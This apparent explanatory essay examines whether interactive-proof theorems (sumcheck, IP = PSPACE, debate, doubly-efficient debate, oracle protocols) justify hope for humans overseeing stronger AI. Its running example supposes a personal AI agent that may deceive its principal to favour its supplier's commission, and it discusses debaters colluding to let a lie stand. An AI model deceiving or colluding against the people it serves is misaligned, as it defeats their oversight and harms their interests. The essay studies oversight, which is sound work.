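# What the interactive-proof analogy for AI debate assumes about the verifier

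## What do the theorems prove about a weak verifier?

An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful but untrusted *prover*, who argues for a claim, and a weak *verifier*, who asks questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985 and within a few years proved that such a verifier can check claims far harder than any it seems able to settle alone. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have cited those theorems as grounds for hope that people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Their best-known proposal is *debate*, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue before a human *judge*, who picks the winner.

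Suppose a woman asks her personal AI agent to insure her house. The agent reads several dozen policies, buys one, and reports that it has found her the best cover for the money. The agent's *supplier*, the company that trains, hosts and updates it, earns a commission from one of the insurers. The woman is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The *loyalty question* is whether the agent serves her, which includes what it did, why it chose that policy, how it will behave next year, and what would count as serving her at all. She is badly placed to answer it because she has not read the policies and would compare them less well than the agent if she had. She appears to be in the verifier's position, that of a weak party who must decide whether to believe a strong one. How far the resemblance goes depends on what the theorems prove and from what premises.

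### Two guarantees

These theorems come from complexity theory, a branch of computer science that deals with yes-or-no questions. An *input* is the string being asked about, and a *language* is the set of all inputs for which the right answer is yes. For example, one language contains every pair of a logical formula and a number where the number is exactly how many settings of the variables make the formula true. The pair ("$x_1$ or $x_2$", 3) is in this language because three of the four settings make the formula true, so ("$x_1$ or $x_2$", 4) is not. With a thousand variables, the count may be too hard for anyone to work out, but the question still has one right answer and an undisputed meaning.

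A proof system for a language $L$ has to give two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can bring the verifier to accept a true claim. *Soundness* means that no dishonest prover can bring the verifier to accept a false one, except with small probability. Write $V$ for the verifier, $P$ for the honest prover and $x$ for the input. The definition that Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, take over from the classical literature then comes to this:

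$$x \in L \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P] \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon_c$$

$$x \notin L \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P'] \;\le\; \varepsilon_s \quad \text{for every prover } P'$$

The error rates $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ must add up to less than 1. They don't have to be small at first, because the verifier can push both towards zero by repeating the conversation many times and counting the acceptances.

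Completeness concerns one particular prover that follows its instructions, but the words "for every prover" in the second line extend soundness to every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power that is trying to deceive the verifier. The verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the prover. In László Babai's fable *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), the prover is Merlin, an "infinitely intelligent but never trusted magician", and the verifier is an impatient King Arthur.

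Acceptance is strong evidence for the claim, but a rejection shows only that this prover failed to make the case on this occasion. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) points out that dishonest provers may well lose even when the claim is true.

### P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP

Complexity theorists measure how weak the verifier is and how hard the claims are by how fast the amount of computation grows with the length $n$ of the input. Their main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, which they treat as feasible, and exponential growth, such as $2^n$, which they treat as infeasible. For an input of 100 symbols, $n^2$ is ten thousand and $2^n$ is a number with thirty-one digits.

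P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as testing whether a number is prime. NP is the class of problems where a yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate is hard. The standard example is deciding whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true, because anyone who has such a setting can plug it in and check.

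PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. Because a machine can reuse its memory, it can try all $2^n$ settings of a formula one after another, keeping only a running count. It can also work out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns by trying every line of play in sequence.

NEXP is larger still. Its certificates may be exponentially long, which is too long for a polynomial-time verifier to read, and checking them may take exponential time.

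Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than NP, and therefore larger than P. Almost all of them believe PSPACE is strictly larger than P, but nobody has proved it. In every theorem below, the verifier is limited to polynomial time.

### A conversation about a sum

If the prover can only hand over a written certificate, the verifier can, by definition, check only problems in NP. Conversation lets it check more, through a technique now called the sumcheck protocol. *Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the protocol, which is small enough to work through by hand.

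Take the formula "$x_1$ or $x_2$" again, and suppose the prover claims that three settings make it true. The verifier first turns logic into arithmetic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then the expression

$$x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, and the number of true cases is the sum of its values over the four settings, $0+1+1+1 = 3$. All the arithmetic happens with the integers mod 11, meaning the numbers 0 to 10, with anything outside that range brought back into it by adding or subtracting elevens. The translation matters because the expression also has values at places where the formula has no meaning. Nobody can say whether "5 or 3" is true, but $5 + 3 - 15$ is a perfectly good number.

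The verifier could add up four values without help. It pretends that it cannot, because with a hundred variables it really could not.

In the first round the verifier asks for the sum with the first variable left open, as a polynomial in $X$. For $x_2 = 0$ the expression gives $X$, and for $x_2 = 1$ it gives $X + 1 - X = 1$, so the honest prover sends

$$X + 1.$$

The verifier can check that this polynomial fits the claim, but not that it is the right polynomial. The values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as claimed. The verifier then draws a random number from 0 to 10, say 5. The claim "the count is 3" now becomes the claim "with $x_1$ set to 5, the rest of the sum is $5 + 1 = 6$".

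In the second round the prover fixes $x_1 = 5$, leaves the second variable open and sends $5 + Y - 5Y$, that is,

$$5 - 4Y.$$

The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6, so this check passes too. The verifier draws again and gets 3. The prover has now committed to the value $5 - 12 = -7$, which is 4 mod 11, for the expression at (5, 3). No sum remains, so the verifier can check this value itself. It puts 5 and 3 into the expression, gets $5 + 3 - 15 = -7$, which is again 4 mod 11, and accepts.

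Suppose the prover lies and claims a count of 4. If it sent the true polynomial $X + 1$, the verifier would reject the claim, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. So the prover has to send a different polynomial. This must also be a straight line, because the expression has degree one in each variable and the verifier rejects anything of higher degree. Suppose it sends $2X + 1$. The values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, so the first check passes.

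Two different straight lines agree in at most one point, and $2X + 1$ agrees with $X + 1$ only at $X = 0$. If the verifier draws 0, the false line and the true line have the same value, so the prover can be honest for the rest of the conversation. After any other draw, the prover has a new false claim to defend. If the draw is 5, the prover has committed itself to $2 \cdot 5 + 1 = 11$, which is 0 modulo 11, while the true value is 6. It now needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, such as $5 + Y$. That line agrees with the true one, $5 - 4Y$, only at $Y = 0$. If the verifier then draws 3, the prover's line gives 8, but the verifier computes the true value, 4, and rejects the claim.

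In each round the prover escapes with probability at most 1/11, so over the two rounds it succeeds with probability at most 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Babai and colleagues give the general bound. With $m$ variables, degree at most $d$ in each, and random draws from a set $I$ of numbers, a false claim survives with probability at most

$$\frac{d\,m}{|I|}.$$

An 18 per cent chance of fooling the verifier is high, but the bound falls quickly as the modulus grows. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and its arithmetic version has degree at most 10 in each. The count can be as large as $2^{100}$, so the modulus must be larger than that to distinguish every possible count. The prover's chance of fooling the verifier with a false count is then below one in $10^{27}$. The verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates the arithmetic version once, whereas counting directly would take about $10^{30}$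 evaluations.

The argument depends on the prover sending its polynomial before it learns the draw. If it had known the draw would be 5, it could have sent $7X + 4$. The values of that polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11, and its value at 5 is 39, which is 6 modulo 11, the true value. The prover could have answered honestly from then on, and the verifier would have accepted a false count.

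### From counting to PSPACE

Counting is harder than NP, as far as anyone knows. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) extends the technique to all of PSPACE, which is as far as it can go. Every problem in PSPACE can be reduced to deciding whether a formula with alternating quantifiers is true, such as "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$...". These formulas also have an arithmetic version, which roughly replaces "for every" with a product and "there is" with something close to a sum, with extra steps to keep the degrees from growing too large. The prover and the verifier then eliminate one variable per round, much as above.

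IP is the class of languages that have a single-prover interactive proof, and the theorem is that IP equals PSPACE. Mittmann (2006), in an exposition also titled *IP = PSPACE*, explains that a verifier with both randomness and interaction can check in polynomial time exactly those proofs that a prover can generate in polynomial space. The easy half of the proof is showing that the verifier cannot go beyond PSPACE, since a machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation and compute how well the best prover would do.

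This surprised specialists. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of course notes hosted at Boston University, results from 1987 had suggested that conversation might add little to a written proof. The counting result and Shamir's theorem followed in December 1989, thirteen days apart.

### Two provers who cannot compare notes

A detective with two suspects puts them in separate rooms. Babai and colleagues worked out exactly how much a verifier gains by doing the same. In their model several provers, each with unlimited computing power, see the same input. Each talks to the verifier in private, and none can hear the others. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability above $1 - 2^{-n}$ and a false one with probability below $2^{-n}$. MIP is the class of languages with such a proof system, and their theorem is

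$$\mathrm{MIP} = \mathrm{NEXP}.$$

Two provers are enough. So a polynomial-time verifier can check claims whose certificates are exponentially long, without reading more than a sliver of them.

A single prover hears the questions in order and can shape each answer to suit what came before. Adding a second prover lets the verifier hold the first to a fixed table of answers, written down before the questioning began. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then puts one of them, chosen at random, to the second, who does not know what else the first was asked. If the first prover has been adapting its answers, the two provers' answers will sometimes differ. With a thousand questions per run, one run might catch the pair only one time in a thousand, but over ten thousand runs their chance of never being caught falls to about one in 22,000. Once the provers have to answer as a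 fixed table would, the verifier can sample the table to test that it is close to a low-degree polynomial, then run the sumcheck protocol on it.

Unlike Shamir's theorem, this one shows unconditionally that the verifier can check claims no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm could settle, because NEXP is provably larger than P. With a single prover, the same conclusion requires a proof that P and PSPACE differ, which nobody has found. Babai and colleagues point out, however, that the verifier tosses coins, and nobody has ruled out that a coin-tossing algorithm could solve NEXP problems in polynomial time by itself. Hardly anyone believes such an algorithm exists.

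### Two provers who want each other to lose

Debate also uses two provers, but each hears everything the other says, and they have opposite aims. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent is trained to win.

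To examine what debate could achieve in principle, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with $H$, an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, and lets the number of statements grow. As it grows, the game moves up a hierarchy of complexity classes, most of which correspond to a familiar way of training AI.

| What happens | What the outcome decides | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
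|---|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | $H(q)$ | P | supervised learning |
| One agent offers $x$, the judge checks it | $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$ | NP | reinforcement learning |
| One agent offers $x$, the other replies $y$ | $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | two-round games |
| The number of statements grows polynomially with the question | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | PSPACE | games of variable length |

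In the formulas $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". In the third row, for instance, the first agent wins if it can find a statement that holds up against every possible reply. ($\Sigma_2$P is a class between NP and PSPACE.) The bottom row is the theorem

$$\mathrm{DEBATE} = \mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

The proof takes two lines, because every PSPACE problem can be written as a game in which one side picks the "there is" moves and the other picks the "for every" moves. If both sides play perfectly, the side that is right wins. The judge only has to read the final position. In Go, for example, a beginner can't judge a professional's opening move but can count the score when the game is over.

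The paper's best example is about counting the primes below some huge number. Alice gives a total and must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on.

A small example shows how little the judge has to do. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She correctly puts four below 8, which leaves three between 8 and 15, one too many. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice puts one prime between 8 and 11, which leaves two between 12 and 15. Bob disputes that range, and she puts one prime in the pair 12 and 13, which leaves one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair. Alice concedes that 14 is not prime, so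 she has to maintain that 15 is. After a few subtractions, the judge only has to test whether 15 is prime. It is three times five, so Bob wins. If Alice had said six, every path Bob could choose would have ended at a number about which she was right.

Each round halves the disputed range, so a range of 16 numbers takes four rounds and a range of $2^{1000}$ numbers takes a thousand. The best direct method Irving and colleagues cite would need about $2^{500}$ steps for the larger range.

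The judge can't replace Bob by tossing a coin to choose the halves in this game. Alice can keep her lie in one half each time, so a coin would lead the judge to the number 15 only once in sixteen tries, and in the large case practically never. The sumcheck protocol works without an opponent because a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a random point nearly always exposes it. Babai and colleagues note that PSPACE describes a game between two players, and that a polynomial-time player tossing coins can replace the one who makes the "for every" moves. Debate keeps that second player, which makes the mathematics simpler and removes the need for randomness, but it then depends on Bob. If he points to the wrong half, through incompetence or collusion with Alice, the false count of seven stands.

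### From theorem to hope

Irving and colleagues see their theorem as grounds for hope about supervising AI. If a polynomial-time judge can steer debaters to the right answer on any PSPACE question, then in principle a weak judge can supervise systems exponentially more capable than itself. The capacity of the models and the skill of the people who train them would limit such systems, rather than the judge's feedback. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, presented the same hope to a general audience and acknowledged that people might turn out to be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts.

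In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that OpenAI had raised these theorems when it first approached him about spending a year on safety work. People there argued that results such as IP = PSPACE looked like "an excellent model" for what AI safety needs, with a powerful AI in place of the mathematical prover. Aaronson included interactive proofs among eight approaches to AI safety, but he was less enthusiastic about them than OpenAI was. In an earlier blog post, he had considered whether such theorems could help people verify a powerful AI and answered "maybe, on some level".

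Aaronson added that the idea would need more work. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), the text of a talk to researchers at the UK's AI safety institute, he was still hopeful, and he still objected that the theorems require a mathematical statement of the thing to verify, and that "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" is not one.

Other papers have continued to build on the analogy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from the surprising ability of limited verifiers to judge far stronger provers, but also note that IP = PSPACE fails when the computation has to consult a black box such as human judgement. Hammond and Adam-Day train neural networks as both prover and verifier, as a step towards safer AI systems. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, write that an interactive proof with an AI model as the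 prover and a human as the verifier "closely resembles" what safe training requires. The most recent example, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), lets the verifier control the execution of the prover model, so the verifier can rewind the model and ask again, which no classical verifier could do.

The theorems support part of this hope. They prove that a gap in computing power, even an exponential one, does not by itself make a claim impossible to check. This refutes the quick argument that nobody can check the work of something much cleverer than themselves.

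Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" because they do not expect provers built with practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The analogy also uses an algorithm, $H$, in place of the human verifiers, whom they call "fuzzy humans". They acknowledge this and leave it to experiment whether real judges are good enough. For the woman with the insurance policy, the substitution of $H$ matters more than the limits of the provers, since she would be taking the place of $H$. The verifier in these theorems has the following things, which she may lack.

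- A fixed language. Before the conversation starts, every possible input already has a right answer, and the verifier knows which question it is judging.
- The whole input. The verifier could put 5 and 3 into the formula because it had the formula, and the judge could test 15 because 15 was there to test.
- Error-free execution. The verifier is an algorithm, and the only mistakes the theorems allow for come from unlucky draws. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) departs from this tradition by letting a human verifier carry out a check incorrectly.
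- Coins the prover cannot predict, or something that does their work. With two cooperating provers the verifier also needs to keep them apart. In debate it needs no coins, but it does need an opponent who is able and willing to expose a lie.
- A task that ends with the verdict. Once the verifier has accepted or rejected, it has nothing left to do, whereas the woman would still have to decide what to do about the policy and the agent.

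## Does the result survive when a person's judgement sets the standard?

In the counting example, the verifier caught the lie by putting 5 and 3 into a formula with only two variables and an "or". Most of the woman's questions about her insurance don't come in that form. Whether it is reasonable to exclude gradual water damage, or whether a low premium makes up for slow service, depends on what she would say if asked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and people have to judge whether it is, in the worst case in court.

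### Judgement as a black box

Theorists handle such cases by adding an *oracle*, a black box that answers queries but whose workings nobody in the protocol can inspect. Formally it is a function $\mathcal{O}$ that takes a question of some fixed length and returns yes or no in a single step. The rest of the task is a program $M$, which for a language model means a set of instructions in ordinary language, and $M$ may consult the oracle whenever it likes. The language then consists of the inputs for which the program, with the oracle's help, ends in yes:

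$$x \in L \iff M^{\mathcal{O}}(x) = 1.$$

The woman's instructions might be to list every policy that covers the house, drop any with an exclusion she would find unreasonable, and take the cheapest of the rest. Finding the cheapest is ordinary computation, but deciding whether she would find an exclusion unreasonable requires the oracle. An oracle can also represent anything else the parties can query but not look inside, such as a search engine or a camera.

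The provers have access to the oracle too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in practice, a trained model can predict what people would say, whereas the verifier asks real people. Only the verifier's queries take up human time, so the theory tries to keep their number small.

The sumcheck protocol fails in this setting, and the two-variable example shows why. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a policy excludes floods and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ do the same for subsidence. The woman can say whether she would object to each of the four possible policies. But the verifier needs her answer at the point (5, 3), and she has none because no policy has a 5 for floods and a 3 for subsidence.

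Someone might try to work out an answer for her. Exactly one polynomial of degree one in each variable agrees with her four real answers. Write $f_{10}$ for her answer about the policy that excludes floods but not subsidence, and so on. Then the value of that polynomial at (5, 3), mod 11, is

$$8f_{00} + f_{10} + 10f_{01} + 4f_{11}.$$

If she objects to every policy except the one with no exclusions, her answers follow the "or" formula and the sum is 15, which is 4 mod 11, the same value as before. Previously, the verifier had the rule and could compute the 4 from that alone. Now it needs all four of her answers, because each one affects the result. With a hundred features instead of two, it would need her answers on $2^{100}$ policies. A sufficiently powerful prover could still compute the value, but the verifier couldn't check it.

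### What one prover loses

A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that the two classes differ for almost all oracles, meaning that if you fixed the oracle's answer to every possible question by tossing a coin, the classes would differ with probability one. MIP = NEXP, the corresponding theorem for proof systems with several cooperating provers, also fails for almost all oracles.

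Chang and colleagues also showed that, for almost all oracles, a single prover cannot even cover co-NP, the class of problems in which a *no* answer has a short certificate. Suppose a policy has a hundred conditions, each of which may or may not hold when a claim is made. The agent asserts that the woman would not call the outcome unfair in any of the $2^{100}$ possible situations. A single unfair situation would refute this, but a dishonest agent won't name it, and if there is only one, she will practically never find it by trying situations at random. In sumcheck, checking a random point nearly always exposes a lie, but here one unfair situation has no effect on her judgement of the others.

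The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving now works, has turned this into a heuristic. According to Chen and colleagues, the team holds that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team doesn't define a non-relativising result exactly, and it would welcome a counterexample because non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The heuristic applies only when something like a person does the verifying. If a computer program can check the answer, the older techniques remain available. Relativising is also not sufficient, because a shared oracle models only the limits of human intuition, and a second oracle is needed to model those of machine intuition.

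A random oracle is also less predictable than a person. Someone who objects to paying the first £500 of every claim will also object to paying the first £1,000, but a random oracle's answers to those two questions are independent. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some regularity in human judgement could make a single prover sufficient.

### What a rival restores

Debate gets PSPACE back with no assumption about the oracle at all. One debater still picks the "there is" variables of a formula and the other picks the "for every" variables, but the formula may now contain calls to the oracle:

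$$\exists x_0\,\forall y_0\,\exists x_1\,\forall y_1 \cdots\; \varphi^{\mathcal{O}}(x_0, y_0, x_1, y_1, \ldots)$$

By the end, the debaters have set every variable to 0 or 1, so the judge evaluates $\varphi$ at an ordinary point and asks the oracle only genuine questions. The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of $\varphi$, so it still holds with an oracle. In the insurance example, the rival names the one unfair situation out of $2^{100}$, and the woman judges it.

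The same exchange, competition in place of algebra, works for larger classes.

| Class to reach | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing provers |
| NEXP | two cooperating provers who cannot communicate | two competing provers, and everyone can question separate copies of each |
| RE | two cooperating provers who share entangled quantum bits | two competing provers who can point into a memory of unlimited size |

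RE contains every problem in which a computer with unlimited time could eventually confirm a yes answer. That row is mostly of theoretical interest, since no real computer has unlimited memory. The NEXP row is more practical. It uses *cross-examination*, a technique Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to earlier work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Copies that can't communicate with each other have to answer as if from a fixed table, like the separated provers in MIP = NEXP. This is easy to arrange with a language model by deleting the earlier messages from its context and asking again.

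The guarantee in the right-hand column requires the provers to be opponents and assumes that both play perfectly, whereas the theorems in the middle column hold even if the provers are on the same side.

### One step out of a long transcript

The original debate theorem lets both provers compute without limit, and an honest prover may need that power to find the winning move. Real systems don't have it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore defined *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest prover must be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power, and the verifier does much less work than either.

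1. Everyone has the input $x$, the program $M$ and access to the oracle. Prover A claims that the program ends in yes, and prover B disputes this.
2. A writes out a transcript of all $T$ steps of the computation, ending with the answer.
3. B names one step that it says is wrong, together with the earlier entries on which that step relies.
4. The verifier reads those entries and redoes that one step. If the step is ordinary computation, the verifier does it alone. If it is a question to the oracle, the verifier asks the person once. A wins if the entry was right, and B wins if it was wrong.

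If the true answer is yes, A can write an honest transcript, and no challenge will succeed. If the true answer is no, a transcript that ends in yes must contain at least one entry that doesn't follow from the entries before it. B finds such an entry by running the program itself and comparing the results with A's transcript. So an honest prover only has to run the computation once, and the verifier asks a person at most one question, however large $T$ is.

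Suppose the agent has compared 40 policies of 50 clauses each, judging for each of the 2,000 clauses whether the woman would find it reasonable. It has marked one exclusion as reasonable that she would reject. A rival agent that has done the same comparison points to that clause, and she reads it and rejects it, so she has checked the comparison by reading only one of the 2,000 clauses.

A variant without cross-examination works more like the game about primes. A describes the state of the computation at its halfway point, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this with that half until one step is left. A million-step computation takes about 20 rounds.

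The person who asks the question doesn't need to supply the plan either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and leaves the model to devise a literature review, justify it and carry it out. The program $M$ then amounts to "check that every step of the plan is clearly correct, then execute it". If the model discards a study as methodologically flawed and the rival objects, human raters look only at that study.

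The result requires, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues state, that the models can write out their reasoning in steps that a person could have judged, given enough time and care. The protocol saves a person from reading the transcript, but it doesn't help if there is no readable transcript. For example, an agent might prefer one insurer because of a pattern across a million claims records that it can detect but can't put into words. Its rival would then have no wrong line to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful systems may do computations of this kind, and they leave the problem open. Giving both provers unlimited computing power would cover more cases, but it would also allow obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly locate.

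They also acknowledge that the model assumes the provers can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, which may overestimate real systems. People answer the verifier's questions only during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, but nobody consults a person, and the system accepts A's answer unless B points out a flaw. In that case the woman may never hear about the disputed clause.

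### Can one prover be enough after all?

Chen and colleagues point out that debate needs two AI models of equal ability, with proper incentives to oppose each other, and that one of them must be telling the truth. They would rather not depend on an opposing model, so they ask what a single prover can do when the computation uses an oracle.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan (2025) that no interactive proof relativises for all computations. Suppose a computation queries a random oracle a thousand times and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a verifier who wants to catch a lie has to check all thousand, and the prover saves it no work. If a rival prover could point out a false answer, the verifier would need to check only that one.

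The first way around this is to assume that the computation is *$\varepsilon$-robust*, meaning that changing up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers never changes the result. The verifier then only needs to spot-check the answers. In the simplest of the robust protocols, the prover records every question and answer and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from altering the list later. The prover then uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that a list with this fingerprint makes the program output yes. Finally, the verifier checks $2/\varepsilon$ randomly chosen entries by asking the oracle those questions.

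If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the entries are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 0.135,$$

and repeating the procedure makes it as small as anyone likes. If fewer are false, they can't have changed the result. For a computation that tolerates 1 per cent of wrong answers, that means 200 questions, whether the program asked ten thousand or ten million.

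The second way is to assume instead that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. It then has an answer at points such as (5, 3), and the old algebra works again. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random point.

The resources that the four protocols need depend on the assumptions. In the table, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}$, and $d$ is the number of layers when later questions depend on earlier answers.

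| Assumption | Holds against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no question depends on an earlier answer | provers with unlimited power | $O(\sigma/\varepsilon)$ |
| Robust computation with $d$ layers of questions | provers with unlimited power | $\tilde{O}(\sigma d/\varepsilon)$ |
| Robust computation of either kind | polynomial-time provers | $O(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Low-degree oracle, any computation | polynomial-time provers | 1 |

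(The notation $O(\cdot)$ ignores constant factors, and the tilde ignores logarithmic ones as well.)

The single query in the bottom row depends on the oracle being a low-degree polynomial, and it's hard to see a person as one. Chen and colleagues have other oracles in mind, such as a database, which a standard construction can extend to a polynomial, and they describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. For human judgement, robustness is the more promising assumption. They argue that it's natural because people make mistakes anyway, and a conclusion that flips when a few answers change doesn't mean much. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority.

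Simply repeating each question is not enough to make that suggestion work. Suppose the choice of policy depends on 100 judgements, each of which could change the outcome, and nine people answer each question. Changing five of the 900 answers can reverse one majority and with it the result. The computation therefore tolerates only four changed answers, and the spot check takes 450 questions, whereas putting each original question to one person would have taken 100. Spot checks save effort when many judgements each contribute a little to the result. But a single exclusion can make a household policy worthless, and that case resembles the odd-or-even example. Chen and colleagues list which realistic oversight tasks are robust as an open question.

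### Twenty bits and an afternoon

Debate still looks better on the number of questions, and a more recent theorem shows how little the judge needs to inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to decide every case correctly. They prove that the problems for which $O(\log n)$ bits suffice, where $n$ is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long advice string that depends only on the length of the input.

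The proof turns cross-examination on the judge's own work. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The judge would normally run some procedure on the transcript to decide who won, and that procedure is equivalent to a circuit of simple logic gates. Instead of running it, the judge lets Alice write down the value of every gate. Bob then writes down the address of one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the value Alice gave for that gate, and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates this comes to

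$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A circuit with a million gates needs about 23. There is also a lower limit. A judge who reads $k$ bits one after another, choosing each in the light of the last, can reach fewer than $2^k$ different places, so if every bit of the input matters to the answer, the judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ of them. Letting the judge toss coins lowers that limit by at most three bits.

A tiny number of queries is enough for a million-bit input, but the paper's figure of around 20, which it gives for any problem however hard, is the lower limit. The formula gives 43 queries if the judge's procedure needs a circuit of $n^2$ gates, and 63 if it needs $n^3$ gates.

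These numbers count bits, but the time a person needs to make a judgement isn't proportional to the number of bits. Most of the 23 bits are an address, and the last three settle something like whether "1 and 0" equals 0. A judgement about an insurance clause also comes out as one bit, but the person judging it may need an afternoon with the policy. Doubly-efficient debate takes some account of this, because the verifier's running time grows with the length of the question. Debate query complexity does not, and it also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure everybody knows. The 2026 paper proves that a judge need look at very few places in a debate, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to judge what is there. It lists as open problems what happens when the debaters have limited power and when the protocol has to consult human values through an oracle.

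### The oracle has the last word

In all these protocols with an oracle, the verifier compares the prover's claim with the answer the program would give with the oracle's replies filled in. The oracle's own replies can't be checked against anything, because the definition of the language, $x \in L \iff M^{\mathcal{O}}(x) = 1$, makes them true by stipulation.

Suppose the agent must record, at one step of its transcript, whether the insurer that pays the commission settles its claims promptly. The woman would say yes because she has seen the advertisements, but the insurer disputes most claims. The agent writes "yes". If the rival challenges this step, the verifier asks the woman, she says yes, and the agent wins. The rival loses although it was right about the insurer, because under these rules the correct entry is the one that predicts her answer. Robustness in Chen and colleagues' sense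 doesn't help, because it protects against a prover that misreports her judgement, and this agent has reported it accurately.

A person's judgement is the right standard for some questions. If the step had asked whether she would rather pay a higher premium for better cover, her considered answer might be all there is to know. But she can be mistaken about how many claims an insurer disputed last year.

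Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that human judgement is fallible in many ways, and they ask whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some queries incorrectly. Stating that problem requires a standard of correctness separate from the oracle, which their theorems don't have. The theorems guarantee the conclusion the person would have reached by working through every step herself, including the steps she would have got wrong.

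## Does the verifier know what question is being judged?

That guarantee covers the steps of one particular program, and someone has to choose the program before the debate begins. The theorems' set-up fixes the language $L$ and gives every party the same program $M$, which would decide the question if someone had time to run it. Even when the prover devises its own plan and then justifies it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give every party the code of the machine that checks the justification.

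A more recent protocol has the same premise. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, study debates in which Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and Bob picks one to pursue. Alice can invent the sub-claims as she goes along, but the rule that turns their answers into an answer to the original claim is one that "all parties agree on at the beginning". In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds of them do. If there is really no majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so when Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he catches her with probability at least

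$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14.$$

The inverse of that number, 4, is the *fractional block sensitivity* of her argument, which measures how easily a few false sub-claims could overturn the conclusion while escaping a random check. If the conclusion required all $q$ sub-claims to be true, the sensitivity would be $q$, because one false sub-claim would overturn it.

Suppose the woman's agent has made 100 choices for her this year and claims to have served her. One disloyal choice makes the claim false if the agreed rule is that every choice must have been loyal, but 49 leave it true if only most must have been. The theorem holds under either rule, so it doesn't help choose between them. The rule also affects whether a debate is feasible, because Alice loses at once if her argument exceeds a sensitivity limit set in advance. With a limit of 4, an agent that made 100 loyal choices would lose under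 the stricter rule. With a limit of 100 it could win, but one random check would then find a single disloyal choice only one time in a hundred.

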